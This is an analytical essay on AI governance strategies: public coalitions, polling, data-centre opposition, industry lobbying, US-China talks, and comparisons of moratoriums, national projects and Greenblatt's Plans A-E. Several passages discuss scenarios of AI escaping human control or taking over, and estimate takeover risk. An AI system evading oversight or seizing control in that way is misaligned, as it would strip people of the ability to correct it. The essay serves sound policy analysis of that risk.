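Treaties, compulsory limits and threats of sabotage all depend on political leaders who want to slow AI development, and few leaders in Washington or Beijing do. Supporters of a broad coalition hope to give leaders an electoral reason to slow down by uniting people who worry about extinction with people who worry about jobs, children, electricity bills, their faith or their country's independence. If these groups agree on a demand, politicians who ignore it risk losing elections. Congress might then pass laws it would otherwise reject, and a president might negotiate a treaty without believing that superintelligence is dangerous.

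The insider strategy is to persuade a few officials and executives instead of building a public movement. The AI Futures Project has had some success with it, since Vice President JD Vance read its first scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. Insiders can make a precise technical request and get a result within months, which suits people who expect superintelligence soon. But officials may not listen, and those who do may lose their jobs. When the group published Plan A, it told Axios that the plan was worth recommending even if the audience was "probably not going to listen". A public movement takes longer to build, but it doesn't depend on one official staying in office.

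### Who has joined

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 700 people signed initially, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number at over 50,000. Signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry.

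Famous signatories don't guarantee that a petition will have an effect. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reports that Silicon Valley ignored the institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) added organisations that can campaign. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Hardin (2026) reports in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that they drafted it in workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The declaration repeats the demand about superintelligence as just one of its 33 principles. Others would require safety tests for chatbots, labels on AI-generated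 content and criminal penalties for some executives.

The Future of Life Institute also helped organise the declaration, and it is spending up to $8 million on advertising in five states. The two coalitions are therefore less independent than their different memberships suggest.

### Opposition to data centres

Local opposition has the most direct effect on AI companies. An opinion piece in The Brussels Times reports that local opponents blocked or delayed about 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some required approval for new data centres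 rather than banning them.

Exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having a data centre nearby. Earlier CBS polling found that people worried mainly about the environment and local resources. People who thought AI would do more harm than good were also more likely to object to a nearby data centre.

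Blocking data centres could slow AI development by making compute scarcer, but companies can build elsewhere. Cato points to Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. If enough projects move abroad, a future agreement would have more countries to inspect, and total compute might hardly fall. Local opposition would reduce the risk more reliably if communities let companies build only in return for safety rules. That would require a deal at state or national level, because a town council can't supervise the training of a frontier model.

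### What the polls measure

Campaigners often say that 64 per cent of Americans oppose building superintelligence until it is proven safe. The figure comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The 64 per cent combines 30 per cent who said nobody should ever develop "superhuman AI" with 34 per cent who would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and rated reasons for and against it. Most people hadn't thought about the subject this closely, so the survey may show what they would think after a short briefing rather than what they already thought.

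The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, has overstated one of its results. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Max Tegmark as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone except the 5 per cent who wanted development "as quickly as possible", so it also includes about 11 per cent who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, as well as people with mixed or no views.

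The institute's next poll, *AI Principles* (2026), surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, and 69 per cent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it was proven safe. Less partisan pollsters also find broad support for regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

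Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll by AIPI, a think tank that favours regulation, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of choices on 10 and 11 June. "Guardrails" meant compulsory safety and security measures for advanced models. The ban covered any system more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
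|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation or guardrails | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| No regulation or a ban | 17% | 63% | 19% |
| A ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Local data centres without AI rules, or no local data centres | 21% | 57% | 22% |
| Local data centres with AI guardrails, or no local data centres | 47% | 38% | 15% |

Supporters and opponents of a ban could both truthfully cite the poll. Voters preferred a ban by 63 to 17 per cent on one question, but preferred guardrails to a ban by 66 to 21 per cent on another. In the same poll, 82 per cent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which is close to the ban that only 21 per cent chose. Agreeing with a statement doesn't require people to give anything up. The poll's description of guardrails also included stopping AI from evading human control, so respondents could reasonably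 think they were getting the ban's main benefit without its cost.

The last two rows support the idea of a bargain. Most voters would rather have no data centre than an unregulated AI industry, but more would accept a data centre with guardrails than reject it. Those guardrails could include help for workers who lose their jobs, so the result doesn't show how many people would accept a data centre in exchange for safety rules alone.

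### Questions that mention China

Most American voters still favour caution when a pollster mentions China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters in which eight in ten preferred careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) describes an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority chose stricter rules even if that might give China the lead.

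The argument about China persuades some people. In an earlier poll by America's New Majority Project, a partisan pollster, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 per cent after respondents considered the threat of Chinese leadership, though half still wanted limits.

Many Americans want both limits on AI and a US lead in it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June. In that survey, 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34 per cent said it was somewhat important. In AIPI's poll, 64 per cent supported export controls against China and other adversaries, and 55 per cent supported shared safety standards with other countries. These views fit Amodei's combination of regulation and export controls better than a treaty in which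 Washington relaxes those controls. None of the polls included a question about what treaty supporters propose, a verified agreement that would slow both countries equally.

Americans are also poorly informed about the race. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent thought China was ahead and only 12 per cent thought the United States was. Politicians who warn that regulation would end the American lead are therefore speaking partly to people who think China is already ahead.

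### Support and votes

Politicians can ignore a popular demand if it doesn't affect how people vote. Cato cites an October New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1 per cent of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Gallup found that voters ranked them tenth of 11 issues. CBS News found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, which is compatible with the other results because voters can consider an issue major without ranking it first.

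A small group of voters can decide a close election. If 1 per cent of voters switch from one main candidate to the other because of AI, the margin changes by two percentage points. AI can also affect votes through issues that people rank above it, such as electricity bills, which many blame on data centres.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping them. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both won statewide races after making data centres central to their campaigns. But *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters cared most about the economy and preferred Democrats on almost every issue. Many of these candidates might have won without mentioning AI.

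### Industry money

Stan reports that super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections, put $79 million of AI money into 68 congressional races in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state rules. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

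Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress, and he lost. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, attribute his loss to the industry's money. This is doubtful because, according to Stan, Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry didn't get a nominee who opposes regulation.

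In November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

Lobbying may still do harm despite these defeats. The networks spent heavily on safe seats, where money buys goodwill but doesn't decide the race, and a legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores may avoid writing a similar bill. Companies also have expert staff who can follow a bill through months of drafting, after most voters have stopped paying attention. A coalition with unions and professional advocacy groups is better placed to match them than one that relies on petitions.

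### Breadth, precision and party

A broad demand attracts more supporters but gives politicians more ways to satisfy it without reducing catastrophic risk. For example, electricity companies could charge data centres more, and Congress could protect children from chatbots, while the race to superintelligence continued unchanged. Groups whose concerns had been addressed might then lose interest.

Supporters also interpret the shared demand differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell signed the Statement on Superintelligence but described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Project Liberty Institute signed the Pro-Human declaration but wrote that some of its liability provisions would need elaboration. Such differences matter little in a petition, but a law has to define superintelligence, specify who decides that it is safe and set a penalty. The usual reply is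 that legislators can settle these details once public pressure has made them want a law. This approach works better if the coalition names a minimum it won't give up, such as the power to stop a dangerous training run.

A coalition can also become identified with one party. Cato reports that voters who called AI a crucial or major factor were more likely to support Democrats, and several Democrats now promise to investigate technology companies. Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a law he opposes needs many Republican votes. Polls are more encouraging than the party leaders' positions. In AIPI's poll, 62 per cent of Republicans and 70 per cent of Democrats wanted compulsory government review of advanced models. Bannon and the evangelical signatories are valuable because they can make this case to Republicans.

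Success can also provoke a backlash. After the November votes, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national ban on data centres, which Cato condemned as harmful to innovation and an intrusion into local decisions. People who voted only to keep a data centre out of their own town may not support a national ban, and campaigners could lose them as allies by presenting the local votes as a mandate for one.

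### Pressure on one country

Critics say public pressure would restrain only democracies. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's argument that a moratorium in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Whether this is right depends on how China would respond.

Suppose the winner takes everything in the earlier example, where a safe win is worth 1. Voters impose an extra political penalty on the American government if it races, but Chinese leaders face no such penalty.

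| Cost of catastrophe | Pressure needed for the US to pause if China does | Pressure needed for the US to pause even if China races | China's best reply to a US pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.13 | 0.31 | Race |
| C = 5 | None | 0.25 | Pause |

The critics are right at C = 1, where strong pressure makes the United States pause alone and China then races ahead. At C = 5, the same pressure could end the race, because China would rather pause than race against a rival that has stopped. An American promise to pause would also be easier to believe, because voters would punish a president who broke it.

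Chinese leaders' view of the danger is therefore decisive, but American campaigners have little influence over it. According to The Brussels Times, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as fearmongering. Campaigners can reduce the danger by demanding an agreement that binds both countries instead of a pause by the United States alone. The Statement on Superintelligence names no country, so it is compatible with either demand.

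### What earlier campaigns achieved

The American nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s called on the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982. Voters in nine of the ten states that held a referendum that year supported a freeze, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983.

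The freeze never happened. The Senate didn't adopt the House resolution, and in 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed a freeze, won 49 states against a Democrat who supported one. But Reagan softened his language about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed to this. Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons and Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 are other possible explanations. The most plausible lesson is that a campaign can make a leader more willing to negotiate but can't produce a willing partner on the other side.

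More recently, a coalition blocked a federal limit on state AI laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a provision that would have barred states, for up to ten years, from enforcing their own AI laws. Republican governors, Democratic legislators and child-safety groups objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

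It is less clear that public pressure helped produce the laws that states have passed. Legislators in California and New York approved SB 53 and the RAISE Act before the Statement on Superintelligence appeared, although general concern about AI may have helped. Both laws deal mainly with safety plans and incident reports, and neither requires companies to slow down. So far the coalitions have been better at blocking data centres and attempts to remove state rules than at winning limits on frontier AI.

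### Countries outside the two leaders

Governments can form coalitions too. Several countries that don't lead in AI make products that the leading countries need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Japanese companies supply other essential equipment and materials, Taiwan manufactures most of the best chips, and South Korea makes much of their memory. These countries could refuse to supply anyone who exceeded an agreed limit on AI development.

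The refusal would take effect slowly, because existing chips and factories would keep working. The suppliers also depend on the United States for components and military protection. Washington has used this dependence to keep advanced chip-making equipment out of China, and it could resist similar pressure on American companies. A single essential supplier might be able to cut off the supply of machines, but it would face retaliation alone, whereas the members of a coalition would share it.

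The European Union's main advantage is its market. The AI Act already provides for model evaluations and incident reports, and companies that want European customers have a reason to comply. But a company can train a model in the United States and use it for internal research without selling it in Europe, and that use may pose the greatest risk of losing control of AI. Some countries also have talented researchers, such as those at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, although researchers can move more easily than a chip factory.

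European leaders have begun to ask for restraint, but they have not used this leverage. The Brussels Times notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed pacing on 16 September 2026, and eight member states supported a call at the United Nations for control of frontier models. Trump and Xi ignored both at their summit. The article concludes that "rules without leverage are not governance". Nothing suggests that the Netherlands and its partners are willing to bargain with chip equipment, but if they are, this conclusion is too pessimistic.

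China is building a coalition with a different purpose through the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body it promoted. The organization was founded on 29 July 2026 and focuses on open-source models and the Global South. Members may gain technology and a voice in AI governance that they don't have in US-China talks. But countries that rely on Chinese models have little reason to ask China to slow down.

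## How the strategies compare under different assumptions

A strategy that works if alignment is easy may be disastrous if alignment is hard. Three publications compare several strategies, but all three rely on their authors' judgement rather than measurement.

### Difficulty and time

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares three strategies. In cooperative development, governments regulate AI and help careful developers stay ahead so that their systems can defend everyone against dangerous ones. In strategic advantage, the United States or a small alliance takes over its AI companies and races for dominance. In a global moratorium, states jointly stop development above a certain level of capability.

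Which strategy they prefer depends on how hard alignment is and how long it will be until AI can fully replace a human who works remotely. Alignment is easy if today's training methods are enough. It is moderately hard if methods that are still experimental would work, such as tools for inspecting what happens inside a model. It is very hard if it needs fundamentally new ideas or is impossible. Their preferences follow roughly this pattern:

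| Time available | Easy alignment | Moderately hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

If decades remain, ordinary regulation and research have time to work, and governments can still change course. With little time, a single dominant project may be the quickest way to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and hostile states. But if alignment is very hard, the result is what Tegmark calls a suicide race. Martin and colleagues also favour a moratorium when time is extremely short, even if alignment is easy, because society couldn't prepare for misuse in time.

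They assume that all three strategies are possible and that the reader has no initial preference among them, though they call the second assumption unrealistic. They consider a moratorium the safest of the three and the least likely to win political support. The table therefore shows how difficulty and time affect the choice, but not which strategy to pursue.

One reader objected that each entry in the table assumes certainty about how hard alignment is, which nobody has. Losing control of a superintelligence would be far worse than delaying one, so even a modest chance that alignment is hard favours a moratorium. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if alignment is easy, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent under strategic advantage and 15 per cent under a moratorium, because the moratorium might break down. If alignment is hard, the risks are 80 and 40 per cent. The moratorium is then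 safer if the chance that alignment is hard exceeds about 11 per cent.

One writer agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for a moratorium, but replied that a half-successful one could be the worst result, because if careful developers stop and reckless ones don't, the careful developers lose the lead they need to build defences. The same writer said the best argument for strategic advantage is that central control may be safer than letting dangerous AI spread to many people, not that an American superintelligence would be better than a Chinese one.

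### Four scenarios and four harms

Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios on the harms they want to avoid.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Authoritarian lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Lightly regulated industry | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

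On these ratings, the halt does at least as well as every alternative on every harm, so it comes first however a reader weights them. But the ratings are for a halt that governments have already achieved. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving one as a separate drawback that doesn't affect the ratings.

The ranking of the other scenarios depends partly on which harm a reader fears most. Someone most worried about war would prefer the lightly regulated industry to the threat of sabotage, while someone most worried about loss of control would prefer the reverse. The national project is no better than the threat of sabotage on any of the four harms.

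Barnett and Scher accept only the halt and call the other three scenarios reckless. Before halting development, they want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring needed to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They argue that the off switch would also be useful against terrorists, so people who doubt that AI will escape control could support it too.

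Their ratings depend on several premises, and they say their plans would change if these were badly wrong. They expect alignment to be hard, AI to go from roughly human level to far beyond it within a decade, and defences to lag behind some new weapons, especially biological ones. On those premises, Martin and colleagues would also choose a moratorium unless superintelligence was decades away. The two groups therefore disagree more about how confidently anyone can say which situation the world is in than about what to do in a given situation.

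### Political will and time for safety

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from how much governments and companies are willing to do. His Plan A is separate from the AI Futures Project's plan of the same name, which appeared nine months later.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
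|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Almost none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk that AI takes over range from 7 per cent under Plan A to 75 per cent under Plan E. Under Plans C and D, people don't have enough time to do all the safety work themselves, so they try to build AI systems trustworthy enough to hand that work to.

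Events in 2026 suggest that Plan B is not feasible for now. It needs a lead of at least a year, and the average American lead over China is about seven months. Seven months would be enough for Plan C, but only if the leading American companies slowed down together. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks may fall just short of Plan C's two-month minimum.

Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D. Plan A is much safer, but he also considers how likely each plan is. Barnett and Scher focus on the halt because they doubt that work within the other scenarios can reduce the risk much. The disagreement is largely about what careful people inside an AI company can achieve in a few months.

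### When an agreement is worth attempting

An agreement that works may be safer than a race, but a failed attempt at agreement could be more dangerous than either, because the leader might slow down for nothing and then face a rival that has nearly caught up.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if the leader races, 8 per cent if an agreement works and 25 per cent if an attempt at one fails. If p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, the risk of trying is

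8p + 25(1 − p) per cent.

This is lower than the 20 per cent risk of racing when

p > (25 − 20) / (25 − 8), or about 29 per cent.

The next table shows how this threshold moves when one of the three risks changes by four percentage points and the others stay the same.

| Risk that changes | Threshold if it is 4 points lower | Threshold if it is 4 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Racing (20%) | 53% | 6% |
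| Failed attempt (25%) | 8% | 43% |
| Working agreement (8%) | 24% | 38% |

The comparison depends most on the risk of racing and least on the risk under a working agreement. The criticism that an agreement would be imperfect therefore matters little, unless critics mean that it would be about as dangerous as racing.

Doubling all three risks leaves the threshold at 29 per cent, so general pessimism about AI doesn't lower the chance of success needed to justify an attempt, although pessimism about racing in particular does. People who think racing is nearly as dangerous as a failed agreement, as Barnett and Scher probably would, should attempt an agreement even if success is very unlikely.

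Negotiators can make a failed attempt less harmful. The United States would lose little of its lead in failed talks if it slowed down only once an agreement took effect. In the example, cutting the risk after a failed attempt from 25 to 21 per cent lowers the threshold to 8 per cent. Martin and colleagues describe another way, in which states agree in advance on a moratorium that begins only when AI reaches a certain capability, such as fully replacing human researchers. Neither side would give up anything before then, but they might disagree about whether AI had reached that point, or notice too late.

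The chance of success can also change quickly. In May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center said in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that almost no American policymakers supported formal discussions with China on AI governance. Four months later, the two governments announced an AI dialogue. According to the same article, Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments. A dialogue is much easier to agree on than a slowdown, but the episode shows that a frightening new model can change what governments will consider.

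### Export controls and talks

At the first official US-China talks on AI, in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed runaway AI as an academic subject and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that China naturally sees any American proposal for limits as a trap.

By September 2026 the controls were less of an obstacle. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that neither government mentioned them in its early summaries of that month's summit. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said Washington had taken national security controls "off the table".

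The talks then continued despite a further tightening of US chip controls. On 13 November, after Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia, MacCarthy (2026) predicted both stricter controls and continued talks in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*. Three days later, the US restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. It also required licences to export such chips to five countries from which they might be diverted to China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). China threatened countermeasures, but Trump and Xi still met that week.

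These events show that controls are compatible with talks that ask little of either side. It is less clear whether controls help or hinder a verified slowdown. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that China won't accept an effective safety agreement while it thinks it can catch up and doesn't fear reprisals for cheating. If so, pressure has to come before a serious agreement.

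*The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, recommends keeping safety talks separate from the economic contest, because Beijing fears that Washington will use safety as another excuse to contain it. The talks would aim to help each side understand what the other fears about AI and how it is addressing those fears. But if the talks exclude export controls, Washington can't offer to relax them in return for verified limits on AI.

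That offer may also be losing value. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 80 per cent of the chips for China's AI server market in 2026. MacCarthy argues that the controls now mainly push China to become self-sufficient, although he accepts that Chinese chips will remain worse than Nvidia's for training models for some time. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that controls alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. If these critics are right, Washington should trade the controls away soon, while China still wants American chips, but if the Council on Foreign Relations is right, doing so would remove the pressure that makes an agreement possible.

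### Other combinations

Whether a country can pursue both a lead and a treaty depends partly on which comes first. Martin and colleagues think governments could move from cooperative development to a moratorium by gradually tightening their rules. A country that has openly raced for dominance would find this much harder, because its rivals would have joined the race and stopped trusting it. This favours starting with the strategy that is easiest to abandon. But a government that waits too long to race may no longer be able to win.

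Barnett and Scher point out that preventing the spread of dangerous AI and learning what other countries' systems can do would be useful for both a national project and a halt. A government that hasn't chosen between them can start on these measures now.

Public pressure can help companies that want to slow down, because it gives legislators a reason to regulate their competitors too. These companies in turn help campaigners by reporting dangerous incidents or delaying a model even though it hurts their business, since both make the danger harder to dismiss.

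But visible restraint by companies may also persuade legislators that no law is needed. Campaigners could make matters worse if their attacks are fiercer on companies that report incidents than on companies that hide them. The two groups also want different laws. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition, while Amodei wants development to continue under regulation.

### Plans that need every step to work

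The essay *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticises plans that fail if any one of their assumptions is false. Its example is Google's safety plan from April 2025, which it describes as the best from any leading AI company. The essay lists eight conditions that must all hold for the plan to succeed. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the plan has a 43 per cent chance of success. At 80 per cent each, that falls to 17 per cent.

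The essay recommends pursuing several approaches that depend on different conditions. If three independent strategies each have a 40 per cent chance of success, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one works.

Real strategies are not independent. A law, a treaty and a threat of sabotage could all fail because governments never take the danger seriously. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of this, and each strategy has a 40 per cent chance of success overall. If the three are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one works is 58 per cent. That is better than relying on one strategy, but the best addition to a portfolio is a strategy that doesn't depend on the same people changing their minds.

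Strategies can also undermine one another. Because racing destroys the trust that a freeze needs, adding a race to a portfolio may reduce the chance that any strategy in it works. Convergence Analysis recommends measures that support several strategies or, if there are too few, concentrating on a small group of compatible strategies. It also suggests that a plan specify what to do in each situation that might arise.

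The essay praises Barnett and Scher's plan as the broadest published so far, because they consider how each of their four scenarios could end well. It interprets them as claiming that a halt depends on the fewest conditions. That claim is debatable, because governments would have to agree to a halt, inspectors would have to find hidden chips, and the agreement would have to last until researchers had solved alignment.

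The early nuclear age shows why people need a plan for a world that rejects their preferred strategy. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States could use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to force other countries to disarm, even if this took one or two short wars. The physicist Niels Bohr tried to bring Washington and Moscow together to prevent an arms race. Neither got his way, and the world came to rely on deterrence. Convergence Analysis doesn't consider this a secure end state, because deterrence works only while leaders behave rationally.

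### Disagreements about facts and values

Many arguments between supporters of different strategies are about facts. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* gives the example of chip sales to China, citing Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who wrote that many export control decisions depend on how soon one expects superintelligence. Advanced chips could help decide who builds it first if it is close, but if it is far off, the United States may lose more by giving up the Chinese market than it gains by withholding chips.

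Another factual question is how much each extra month of preparation reduces the risk. If most of the difference in risk between Greenblatt's Plan E and his Plan A comes from the first few extra months, a careful company could achieve nearly as much as a treaty. If it comes from the later years, only a treaty could provide enough time.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts about AI, because they concern how bad each outcome would be. Suppose that racing carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction and a 10 per cent risk of a lasting foreign dictatorship, while slowing down carries risks of 8 and 30 per cent. Someone should then prefer to slow down if they consider the dictatorship less than 60 per cent as bad as extinction, and to race if they consider it worse than that.

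Martin and colleagues consider extinction, and futures in which suffering outweighs everything good, worse than an authoritarian regime under which most lives are still worth living. This is partly because people might eventually overthrow or reform a dictatorship, whereas extinction is final. That reason is weaker for someone who thinks AI would make a dictatorship permanent, but whether AI could do so is again a question of fact.

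The comparison between dictatorship and extinction matters only if the winner of a race could control its AI, which Barnett and Scher consider unlikely.
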